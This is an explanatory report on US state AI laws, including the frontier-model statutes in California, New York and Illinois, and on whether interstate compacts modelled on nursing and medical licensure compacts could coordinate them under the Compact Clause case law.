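# Interstate compacts and the coordination of state AI laws

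## State AI laws and the ways to coordinate them

Both Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so most of the binding rules written specifically for AI are state laws, and a company that offers one product nationwide may have to follow several sets of them. States have faced a similar problem with nurses and doctors who work across state lines. One response has been the interstate compact, a binding agreement between states that each member's legislature enacts in substantially the same words. Whether a compact could also coordinate state AI laws depends first on what those laws contain and how much they differ.

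### Why states legislate, and how much

The simplest reason states are regulating AI is that Congress has not acted. In June 2026, federal legislation had stalled while states wrote rules on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, and preventing AI-caused catastrophes, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the 2025 vote against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, argued that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own protections.

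AI is also used in fields that states already supervise. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) points to consumer protection, where states have long been active, and counts at least six new laws in the first half of 2026 on health insurers' use of AI, including laws in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. By 1 July, 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted at least one AI law in 2026.

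Totals vary because the organizations that count AI bills define them differently. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for hundreds of clients, uses a very broad definition that includes study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps a tally, which the Cato Institute reports, and a narrower one of bills aimed at the private sector, which appears in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Brennen gives the count of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which lists data-centre laws separately. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports a Stanford University figure. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups,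 covers bills introduced in 2026.

| Counter | Period | What it counted | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | AI-related bills, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| NCSL, in Cato Institute | 2025 | AI-focused bills and measures | over 1,000 | about 100, in 38 states |
| NCSL, in IAPP | 2025 | private-sector AI bills | 589 | no figure |
| Stanford, in Goodwin | 2025 | AI-related bills that became law | no figure | 150 |
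| NYU, in Brennen | 2025 | AI laws, without data-centre laws | no figure | 159, in 46 states |
| NYU, in Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | AI laws, without data-centre laws | no figure | 109, in 29 states |
| Engine | 2026 sessions | AI-related bills | over 1,500, in 45 states | no figure |

The large numbers on the left are a poor measure of what companies must obey. According to MultiState, fewer than 15% of state bills become law on average, and many that do impose no requirements on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) made this point against the White House AI adviser's description of fifty states going in fifty directions. It classed only 26 of the 136 laws in an earlier MultiState tally of 2025 enactments as directly regulating AI companies. The task of coordinating state AI laws is therefore closer in size to 26 than to 1,208, though the exact figure depends on how one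 defines "directly".

States passed AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. NYU counted 121 laws in 39 states by 1 July 2025 and 109 in 29 states by the same date in 2026, although ten of the states without a new law were still in session. The subjects changed more than the totals, as legislatures moved away from broad statutes on algorithmic discrimination and towards laws on particular products, above all companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Brennen counts more than 100 bills and 14 new laws on these chatbots.

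### The main laws

Three of the most important statutes, in California, New York and Illinois, apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. None of the statutes requires state approval before a model is released. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

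California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

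New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the main institutional change, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules. The attorney general sues for the larger penalties, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

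Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act goes beyond the two earlier laws by requiring each large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the main civil penalties.

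Colorado's law covers automated tools that help decide whether a person gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care, a school place or a public benefit. Much of the law applies to deployers, the organisations that use these tools. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes how the state passed a broader statute in 2024 and postponed its start from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 statute took effect.

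According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new law requires developers to give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with a covered tool, explain the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and provide meaningful human review on request. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general enforces them. The duties or their start date could still change. Proskauer reports that the attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI, which was pending in May, might delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

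The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the summary in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025), the act aims to prevent harm, discrimination and invasions of privacy, requires some disclosures to consumers, and sets up an advisory council and a programme for testing AI systems. The attorney general enforces it. The act also contains a safe harbour, a legal protection for those who follow a named standard or procedure. A company that discovers its own violation through internal review escapes prosecution if its risk management substantially complies with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognised framework.

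### Three kinds of difference

Critics of the state laws usually speak of a "patchwork". Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology firms in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, warns of "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards". "Patchwork" can refer to three problems that call for different remedies. Two laws can define the same thing differently, one can add a duty that the other lacks, or the two can make demands that no company could meet together.

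State laws on automated decisions apply only when a tool has enough influence on the outcome, and states set different thresholds. Goodwin contrasts a "substantial factor" standard with the lower test in Colorado's amended law, which covers any factor that is more than trivial. A hiring tool whose score plays a modest part in the final choice could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not another state's. The employer would have to check each state's law separately to know whether it had any obligations to applicants.

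The definitions in the frontier laws have converged. New York at first identified large developers by how much computing power they used. Its 2026 amendments replaced that with California's revenue test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two thresholds identical. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The two states still differ slightly on what counts as deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes sharing a model with an outsider mainly for research, while New York's exception mentions only development and evaluation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison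 of state and international rules, cautions that such details have often held up legislation. That warning is fair for bills still in progress, such as those in Michigan and Massachusetts, but it applies less to the three enacted laws.

Added duties account for most of the remaining differences between the frontier laws. Illinois requires an audit, while California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but CSIS lists New York's RAISE Act as an exception. States add duties to chatbot laws as well. Most of these laws require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and Oregon also requires that minors be reminded to take a break at least every three hours.

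A company can usually handle added duties by meeting the strictest version everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine expects frontier developers to do roughly this, and describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and together a de facto national standard. But New York's office can write new rules under its statute and California's agency has no comparable power, so two laws that match in 2027 could later diverge without a vote in either legislature.

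Some people fear that state AI laws will make contradictory demands, but there is little evidence so far of laws that cannot both be obeyed. Hypothetically, one state might order chatbot operators to collect identity documents as proof of age while another forbade it. Age checks are a plausible place for such a conflict, since Brennen finds the parties divided over how strict they should be. But Jones names no pair of statutes that a company could not follow at the same time, and Engine's complaint is about the accumulation of obligations, since a firm with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of them. A developer can also meet the main duties in both the New York and Illinois acts, though it may have to do some things twice. A real conflict may well exist among the several hundred state AI laws. The case for coordination does not depend on one, but a documented example would strengthen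 it.

The cost of inconsistent state laws is hard to estimate. Jones writes that they can raise compliance costs but gives no figure. A sound estimate would separate what a company spends to comply with one state's law from the extra it spends because other states' laws differ, since coordination could save only the extra. The frontier statutes illustrate where some of that extra cost arises. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a share of the state's oversight costs and require a disclosure statement, renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The filings, at least, are probably a minor expense for companies with revenue above $500 million. Most start-ups have less revenue than that and are exempt from the heaviest frontier duties, so Engine's concern applies mainly to the laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

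### Four ways to coordinate, and the example of licences

States could join a compact, which would bind them by contract and could create a compact commission of their delegates to make common rules. They could pass matching statutes, either by copying one another, as New York has largely copied California, or by adopting a model law, which is written for states to enact separately with no contract between them. They could refer to a shared standard that an outside body maintains, as Texas does with the NIST framework. Or Congress could override state law through federal preemption, much as Texas and Illinois already override their own cities' AI rules.

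Of these, the compact is the least familiar in technology law, and it is best known for its use in licensing professions. A professional licence is a state's permission to do work that the state otherwise forbids. A nurse who wants to practise in Ohio shows the Ohio board proof of training and a passed examination, and the board can later suspend or withdraw the licence if the nurse endangers patients. Each state bans unlicensed practice within its own territory to protect the people there, so an Ohio licence does not lift Kentucky's ban. Without an agreement between the two states, the nurse needs a second licence to treat patients in Kentucky, even if the training and examination would be the same. A licensure compact is such an agreement, and it lets a person licensed in one member state practise in the others.

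No state licenses frontier developers the way states license nurses. The closest equivalents are the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, where a large developer must have a current statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. But a nursing board judges whether an applicant is competent, while a developer filing under the two AI statutes identifies itself, its owners and its contacts, and pays its share of the costs. A compact that made one state's filing count in another would spare developers some paperwork, but it would not carry over any finding that their models are safe.

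## The legal force of a compact and when Congress must consent

New York could agree to accept a disclosure statement that a developer had filed in Illinois. If the two states' agencies made this agreement by exchanging letters, either legislature could undo it the following year. A compact would give the agreement more force, because the members' matching statutes together form a contract. Under the Constitution, some of these contracts also need Congress's consent. Whether an AI compact would need it depends largely on how much power its members hand over, and to whom.

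### How a compact binds its members

According to the Law Library of Congress' *Interstate Compacts in the United States* (2018), governors often appoint a joint commission to negotiate and draft a compact, though one state can also enact a proposed compact and invite others to pass the same text. Each legislature then treats the text as an ordinary bill, which the governor can veto. A compact may also require a minimum number of members before it takes effect.

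The Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Interstate Compacts are Formal Agreements Between States* explains how separate votes by state legislatures produce a contract. Presenting the text to other legislatures is the offer, and enacting it is the acceptance. Contract law also requires each side to receive something of value, which in a compact is the settlement of a dispute or a joint system of regulation.

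A compact's status as a contract matters most when a member state later passes a conflicting law. A newer state statute normally overrides an older one, but *Every Vote Equal*, a book about a proposed compact on presidential elections, states that compacts override conflicting state laws regardless of when the legislature passed them. One basis for this is the Constitution's Contract Clause, which bars states from passing laws that impair contracts. The Supreme Court held in *Green v. Biddle* (1823) that the clause protects compacts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2022) recounts. A member may still leave on whatever terms the compact sets, and in 2023 the Court let New Jersey leave a compact that set no terms for leaving.

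Courts treat compacts somewhat differently from private contracts, however. Every private contract carries an unwritten duty of good faith, but the Supreme Court has declined to read that duty into a compact. States that want a particular kind of cooperation from one another therefore need to write it into the compact.

*West Virginia v. Sims* (1951) is the leading case on a state that tried to escape its obligations under a compact. Eight states had agreed to clean up the Ohio River and had set up a commission with three members from each state and three from the federal government. West Virginia's legislature joined in 1939 and ten years later set aside $12,250 for the state's share of the expenses, but the state auditor refused to pay. West Virginia's highest court sided with the auditor, reasoning that the legislature had given away the state's police power (its general authority to protect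 health and safety) and had committed future legislatures to spending money.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that no single member, including its courts, can nullify a compact or have the final word on its meaning. Legislatures routinely let agencies make rules, and the Court found nothing in West Virginia's constitution to stop the state from giving an interstate agency that power. It called this delegation "reasonable and carefully limited". The commission could not order a city or company to do anything unless a majority of the commissioners from that city or company's state agreed.

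*Sims* is a weaker precedent for a compact that Congress has not approved, because Congress had approved the Ohio River compact in 1940. The Court also did not address the case of a state constitution that specifically forbids delegation to an interstate body. State courts may be stricter where Congress has not consented, as Colorado's Supreme Court was with the insurance compact in *Amica v. Wertz* (2020).

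### The Compact Clause and the test for consent

Under the Compact Clause, a state may not "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a literal reading of the clause, which would cover every agreement between states, however trivial. In 1802, commissioners from the two states had settled a long dispute by running a line midway between two rival surveys, and both legislatures ratified it the next year. Virginia later asked the Court to void the settlement because Congress had never expressly approved it.

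Justice Stephen Field gave examples of agreements that should not need Congress's consent. Massachusetts might want to send its exhibits for the Chicago World's Fair along New York's Erie Canal, or two states might agree to drain a malarial district on their border. Field thought it absurd to make states threatened by cholera wait for Congress, which might not be in session, before they acted together. The clause therefore applies only to combinations that increase the states' political power and could intrude on what Field called "the just supremacy of the United States".

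Field did not need this rule to decide the case, because the Court also found that Congress had implicitly consented by using the boundary for decades to draw judicial and revenue districts. But later courts adopted the rule, and in 1978 the Supreme Court applied it to an arrangement much more like a possible AI compact. It had many members and a permanent commission, and industry opposed it.

That case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). When a company operates in many states, each state has to decide how much of the company's income it may tax. Congress was considering federal rules on this in the 1960s when the states drafted the Multistate Tax Compact. The compact took effect in 1967, after seven states had joined. Its commission could recommend uniform tax rules and audit companies for member states that asked. Between 1966 and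 1973, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to approve the compact, but none passed. U.S. Steel and other large companies sued in 1972, arguing that the compact was void because Congress had not consented to it.

The Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion relied on four features of it, which amount to four questions:

1. Does the compact let its members exercise powers that they would not have without it?
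2. Do the members delegate sovereign power to the commission?
3. Is each member free to reject the commission's rules?
4. Is each member free to leave?

The answers all favoured the tax compact. Each state could already run the same audits by itself. The commission's rules had no force in a state until that state adopted them, so Powell also found that the members had delegated no sovereign power. The commission could demand documents, but it had to ask a court to compel a company that refused. Members could withdraw by repealing the statute, and four did so during the lawsuit.

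Powell did not say how much weight each question carries, or whether one bad answer would be enough to require consent. He was clearer about what does not count. The companies objected that states acting together had more leverage over them. Powell accepted that this might be so, but considered it irrelevant because the test concerns the states' power in relation to the federal government. The companies also complained that the compact put pressure on other states to join, and Powell replied that any state's policy can put pressure on its neighbours.

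### Agreements too loose to bind

Some cooperation between states may not amount to a compact. Massachusetts and Connecticut each passed a law that let banking companies from elsewhere in New England buy local banks if the buyer's home state offered the same right in return. Opponents called the two laws a compact that lacked Congress's consent. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the laws formed a compact because several typical marks of one were missing. The states had created no joint body, neither law depended on action by the other state, and each legislature could change or repeal its own law alone. The Court gave the most weight to the lack of a mutual obligation, since neither law required other states to adopt the same regional limit.

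These remarks may not be binding precedent, because the Court upheld the laws even assuming that they did form a compact. Lower courts have often followed the remarks anyway, and thirty years later a court relied on them to decide a large tax dispute in California.

California joined the Multistate Tax Compact in 1974. The compact let a company calculate its taxable income in the state using either the compact's formula or any other that state law provided. In 1993 the legislature imposed a new formula that gave double weight to sales. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, six companies paid tax under the new formula and then sought refunds, arguing that the compact still guaranteed them the choice.

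The companies won in the state's Court of Appeal but lost in a unanimous California Supreme Court decision, *Gillette Co. v. Franchise Tax Bd* (2015). Alston & Bird's *Gillette Overturned* (2016) notes that the two courts applied the same test and reached opposite results. According to a summary on JD Supra, the Supreme Court found that the tax compact had none of the marks of a compact identified in *Northeast Bancorp*, and it drew heavily on a brief from the Multistate Tax Commission. The Commission, which ran the compact, had sided with a member that wanted to depart from its terms, and it titled its own account of the case *California Supreme Court Vindicates California and Commission in Gillette*.

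The two tax cases reveal a trade-off for drafters. The freedom that the compact left to its members helped it survive without congressional consent in 1978, but it also let California ignore one of the compact's central terms. Drafters could probably find a middle course, such as letting members leave after a year's notice but forbidding them to change the compact's terms while they remain. The Interstate Commission for Juveniles notes that an agreement generally does not count as an enforceable compact if each state can alter it alone, and the ban on changes would address that weakness.

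### What consent changes

When Congress consents to a compact, the agreement between the states also becomes federal law. The standard authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), which concerned an agreement among 48 states that lets one state take temporary custody of another state's prisoner for trial. New Jersey wanted to try John Adams, who was serving a sentence in Pennsylvania, and Adams claimed the right to a hearing before the transfer.

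A Pennsylvania court had ruled in another case that such prisoners had no constitutional right to a hearing. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could interpret the agreement for themselves, because Congress had consented to it, and that Adams was entitled to the hearing. Congress had consented in advance, in a 1934 statute that approved agreements between states to help one another fight crime.

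Under *Cuyler*, a compact becomes federal law if Congress has authorised it and its subject is one on which Congress could legislate. A compact on AI products sold nationwide would almost certainly meet the second condition. The Law Library of Congress cites a federal appeals court ruling that a compact Congress has consented to becomes federal law even if the Constitution did not require that consent.

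According to the Congressional Research Service, a compact with congressional consent can override inconsistent state law as a federal statute would, and private parties can take disputes about it to federal court. Congress can also attach conditions to its consent, as it did at length for compacts on radioactive waste. Consent may be hard to withdraw. *Withdrawal and Modification of Congressional Consent*, a guide from the commission that runs the compact on supervising adult offenders (ICAOS), reports that two federal appeals courts have thought that Congress probably cannot alter its consent once given, though the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

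Most licensure compacts operate without congressional consent. *Compacts Intersection with State Law* (2024), from APHSA, an association of state human-services agencies, gives the usual justification, which is that states do not intrude on federal interests if they use an agreement only to do what each could do alone. For example, Ohio could pass its own law accepting Kentucky's nursing licences, and a compact lets both states accept each other's licences on the same terms.

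Licensure compacts fit the 1978 questions less neatly than this suggests, because many of their commissions can make rules that bind the members, whereas the tax commission could only make recommendations. The best defence is probably that the federal government does not license nurses in general, so a binding rule about nursing licences does not reduce federal power. AI is a harder case because the federal government buys and uses frontier models and may decide to regulate them.

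### Does the clause still have any force?

*A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality* (Crocker, 2023) argues that the Supreme Court has all but erased the Compact Clause. The Court has never found that an agreement between states violated the clause, and scholars have located only one such ruling by any American court. In that ruling, a Missouri trial judge decided in 2015 against the state's membership in an education consortium, but the appeals court then dismissed the case as moot.

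The law professor Michael Greve, whom Crocker quotes, makes the logical objection. A compact that interferes with federal supremacy would be void anyway, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. If the clause covers only such compacts, it prohibits nothing that the rest of the Constitution does not already prohibit. *The Compact Clause* (2007), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a similar complaint, as did Justice Byron White in his dissent in the 1978 tax case. White thought the clause would add nothing unless it stopped states from agreeing to do some things together that each could lawfully do alone.

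Powell's answer in the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion was mainly practical. Almost any cooperation between states that touches interstate commerce affects some federal interest. If that were enough to require Congress's consent, nearly every agreement would need it. Powell added that the tax compact left Congress with all its powers, including the power to override the compact by law.

The disagreement is largely about what should happen when Congress does nothing. Read literally, the clause bars a compact unless Congress consents, but under the Court's reading a compact usually stands unless opponents win a vote in Congress to stop it. White objected that the Court's reading made Congress legislate to protect an interest the clause was already supposed to protect.

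Other scholars have proposed stricter tests for which agreements need consent, but Crocker also concedes to the Court that none of them is workable, because states can cooperate in too many ways. The article instead proposes a new procedure. Congress would invite states to report possible compacts voluntarily, and its silence after a report could count as consent.

This would give states some protection against a later challenge. But *Cuyler* suggests that a compact could become federal law without a vote in Congress if courts treated silence as full consent. Some states might prefer to risk a challenge under the present test.

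### The test applied to two AI compacts

No court has considered a compact on AI, but two hypothetical compacts illustrate how the 1978 questions might apply. In the first, member states send one another the safety-incident reports that frontier developers file with them, and a commission recommends a common form for the reports. In the second, a commission reviews each new frontier model and can forbid its release in all member states by majority vote.

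| Question | Report-sharing compact | Release-blocking compact |
|---|---|---|
| New powers for members? | No | Uncertain |
| Sovereign power delegated? | No | Yes |
| Free to reject the commission's decisions? | Yes | No, unless each member has a veto |
| Free to leave? | Yes | Depends on the exit terms |

The report-sharing compact would almost certainly not need consent. California, New York and Illinois already require incident reports, and each legislature could decide by itself to let its agencies share them. The greater risk, which *Gillette* exposed, is that a court might find no binding agreement if every member could stop sharing or change the form at will. The drafters should therefore write a firm duty to share, make it conditional on the other members sharing too, and prevent any state from changing it alone.

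The release-blocking compact is harder to assess. None of the three frontier laws requires approval before release, so member states would first have to create the power to block one. A single state might be able to do so within its own borders, subject to the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state burdens on interstate trade. Developers would object that a ban in twenty states amounts to a national ban, since few would build a business on the remaining thirty. The objection is economically plausible, but the 1978 decision gives it little weight because the objection concerns power over companies.

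If the developer held the model back everywhere, people in non-member states might lose access to it too. That would be a more concrete example of the pressure on non-members that the companies complained about. The Law Library of Congress reads *Northeast Bancorp* as suggesting that a compact would need consent if it increased its members' political power at the expense of other states. But no court has yet decided a case on the basis of harm to non-members.

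The second and third questions pose the most serious problem. The commission's orders would have legal force of their own, so a state that had voted to allow a model would still have to keep it out if the commission ordered it. Drafters could borrow the safeguard from the Ohio River compact and require a state's own commissioners to agree before an order took effect there. But a developer might then face different decisions in different member states, which is much of what the compact was supposed to prevent.

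Even without that safeguard, the delegation alone would not determine whether the compact needs consent, because the test is whether the compact threatens federal supremacy. This one could do so if the commission blocked a model that the Defense Department wanted, or one that a federal agency had examined and found safe to release. In either case an interstate body would be obstructing a federal decision. Powell accepted that a potential effect on federal supremacy is enough, so a court would not have to wait for an actual conflict. The release-blocking compact is therefore much more likely than the other to need consent, and a state that joined it without consent would be taking a considerable legal risk.

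Federal hostility to state AI laws changes this analysis less than one might expect. The Trump administration has tried to block such laws, but the Multistate Tax Compact also faced determined opposition in Washington. Its commission boasted of "bottling up" a federal tax bill and lobbied against a treaty with Britain that would have restricted one member's tax methods. White called the result a "hostile stalemate" and took it as proof that Congress should have a say. The majority replied that a federal interest is irrelevant unless the compact gives states power to encroach on federal authority, and that a greater capacity to lobby Congress is not such a power. By that reasoning, critical speeches and failed bills would not make consent necessary where it otherwise was not.

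If Congress enacted a statute giving a federal agency the final decision on releasing frontier models, the commission's power to block them would conflict with federal law, and the compact would probably fail on that ground unless Congress had approved it. A statute authorising the states to act could instead protect the compact. In *Northeast Bancorp*, Congress had already authorised states to admit out-of-state banking companies on their own terms, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that state laws within that authorisation could not infringe federal supremacy.

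Federal hostility also affects whether states could get consent if they needed it. Congress normally consents by passing legislation, which the president can veto. If the release-blocking compact legally required consent, opponents in Washington could stop it by doing nothing, whereas they would have to pass a law to stop the report-sharing compact.

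## How licensure compacts were drafted and adopted

Most licensure compacts have operated without a vote in Congress, but each has needed approval from many state legislatures. Their history is the best evidence of how long an AI compact might take to set up and which states might decline to join.

States have plenty of experience with compacts. The Council of State Governments (CSG), a membership organisation for state governments, counts more than 275 compacts of all kinds and about 2,200 enactments of them, an average of 43 per state. Licensure compacts make up a growing share. The *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report*, from ICNLCA, the commission that runs the nursing compact, includes a CSG tally from August 2025 that lists 423 licensure compact enactments for 17 professions.

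### From first draft to first licence

A profession's own regulators often begin the work. In nursing, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), whose members are the boards that license nurses, set up a task force on multistate regulation in 1996. *Multistate Problem Solving with Interstate Compacts*, a guide from about 2018 by the Council of State Governments (CSG), describes the process that more recent compacts have followed. An advisory group of about 20 state officials and other interested parties meets once or twice over two or three months and recommends what the compact should contain. A drafting team of five to eight people then writes the text, invites public comment and revises it. Supporters brief legislators and look for sponsors in each state. The guide estimates that developing a licensure compact costs $500,000 to $600,000.

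This schedule leaves out the time a profession takes to agree on what it wants. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* (2025), a study of 15 health compacts, measured the gap between the first discussions and the final text. The gap was one year for counselling and emergency medical services (EMS), but 20 years for advanced practice nurses. The first state always enacted the final text in the year it was finished or the next.

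A compact takes effect when a set number of states have enacted it, but practitioners usually cannot use it until a commission, which is created only then, has written the rules and built the data system. Alabama brought the medical licensure compact into effect on 15 April 2015 as the seventh state to enact it. According to Smith's *The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission* (2020), Alabama's regulators did not receive the first application until 7 April 2017, and Colorado issued the first licence 13 days later.

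The table compares six compacts. Nursing has had two, and the table includes only the second. "First use" means the date of the first licence or privilege, or the date when practitioners could begin to rely on the compact. Member counts include territories and the District of Columbia.

| Compact | Final text | States needed | Threshold met | First use | Members, latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
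| Nursing | 2015 | 26 | July 2017 | January 2018 | 43 (2025) |
| Medicine | 2014 | 7 | April 2015 | April 2017 | 46 (August 2026) |
| Psychology | 2015 | 7 | 2019 | 2020 | 43 (August 2025) |
| Physical therapy | 2015 | 10 | 2017 | 2018 | 41 (August 2025) |
| EMS | 2014 | 10 | 2017 | 2020 | 25 (August 2025) |
| Counselling | 2020 | 10 | 2022 | September 2025 | 39 (2025) |

These compacts took roughly three to six years to go from final text to first use, but the slowest step varied. It took about four years for seven states to adopt the psychology compact, which began operating about a year later. The medical compact had its seven states within a year, but the first licence came two years after that. The counselling compact reached the required number of states about two years after its text was ready, and counsellors then waited about three more years to use it.

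Membership figures also overstate how widely a compact operates. Of the medical compact's 46 members, 40 participate fully, two only issue licences and four do not yet participate, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026). The gap is much wider in counselling. When the Counseling Compact (2025) announced its opening in Arizona and Minnesota, the other 37 members were still adopting rules, setting fees, arranging background checks or preparing computer systems. CLEAR's *Tennessee ninth state in Counseling Compact* reports that only nine of the 39 were issuing privileges a year later.

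At the same pace, an AI compact with a final text at the end of 2027 would start work between about 2030 and 2033. A compact only for sharing incident reports might be quicker, since its commission would not have to vet thousands of individual applicants. But AI has no equivalent of NCSBN, which has a board in every state and whose boards have worked together for decades. Someone would first have to bring together the emergency-management offices and the financial regulator that handle the frontier laws.

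### Why nursing replaced its first compact

In 1997, NCSBN's members approved mutual recognition, under which one state's approval counts in the others without a new application. NCSBN released the compact's text in 1998, and the first eight states put it into operation in 2000. Membership eventually reached 25 states, but adoption had slowed by 2013. ICNLCA attributes the slowdown mainly to the compact not requiring criminal background checks. A state with strict checks would have had to admit nurses from states without them. Some states also worried about lost fees and differences in how boards disciplined nurses.

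NCSBN redrafted the compact in 2013 and 2014 to include uniform licensing requirements, among them a federal criminal background check, and its members adopted the new text in 2015. Each of the 25 states in the old compact had to pass a new statute or amend its existing one to join the new one. North Carolina became the 26th state to enact the new compact on 20 July 2017, and nurses could use it from 19 January 2018. The replacement took between four and five years from the start of redrafting, even though most of the states involved already supported a nursing compact.

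More states have joined the second compact than the first, and Massachusetts became its 43rd member in November 2024. The uniform requirements probably helped by removing a known objection. But the pandemic and new federal support came in the same period, so one cannot credit the new text alone for the growth. Advanced practice nurses had less success with the same approach. Only three states enacted their first compact, from 2002, and only four had enacted the rewritten version by August 2025.

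Every member must re-enact a compact when its text changes, which would be a serious problem for AI law because states revise it often, as New York and Colorado have done. If a compact defined "frontier developer" in its text, each member's legislature would have to approve any later change to the definition. CSG's guide recommends a short framework with the details in commission rules, which members can adjust without returning to their legislatures. That would make an AI compact easier to update, but it would also give the commission more power, which would strengthen the argument that the compact needs congressional consent.

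### Who stayed out, and why

California and New York had joined none of the licensure compacts in CSG's August 2025 tally. Illinois and Michigan had joined two each, while Alabama, Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska had each joined 14. This is awkward for an AI compact, because California, New York and Illinois are the three states with frontier AI laws.

Opponents often object to the compact for a particular profession more than to compacts in general. NCSBN's *The Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC) Celebrates Milestone Anniversary in 2025* (2025) lists nine states outside the nursing compact: Alaska, California, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New York and Oregon. But by August 2025, Minnesota had joined nine other compacts and Nevada had joined eight. In Nevada's 2025 session, a state health commission proposed several compacts as a package. The nursing bill did not get a hearing,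 while several of the others advanced.

Opposition from nurses' unions is a large part of the reason some states have not joined the nursing compact. In Michigan, the Michigan Nurses Association and National Nurses United opposed a compact bill that the state House had passed by September 2025. The hospital association, AARP Michigan and the state branch of the American Nurses Association supported it. In New York, National Nurses United and the New York State Nurses Association argue that the compact would lower the state's licensing standards and weaken union protections. They also say it would not address the low pay and poor working conditions that they blame for staff shortages. The New York legislature has repeatedly dropped the compact from Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposals.

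Medical boards have had different concerns. Oregon's board explained its position on joining the medical compact in a January 2023 white paper, and the compact's commission replied with eleven comments. In its updated reply, the commission reports that only 88 of 132,693 applications to use the compact had turned out to be invalid. It also reports growing worry among states since *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that allowed states to ban abortion. A state where abortion is legal may fear that a compact would expose its doctors to discipline elsewhere. The commission answers that no physician has faced discipline for conduct that another state's medical practice act governs. This is reassuring, though the commission has an interest in recruiting members.

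States have more reason to fear losing fees under a nursing compact than under a medical one. A nurse can use one licence across the compact, whereas a doctor still obtains a licence from each state and pays that state's fee. The commission's August 2026 presentation lists a $650 licence fee for California's osteopathic medical board. An AI compact that accepted one state's filing everywhere would raise the same concern, because New York and Illinois charge large developers for a share of their oversight costs. Drafters could let each state keep its charge even if it gave up its separate filing.

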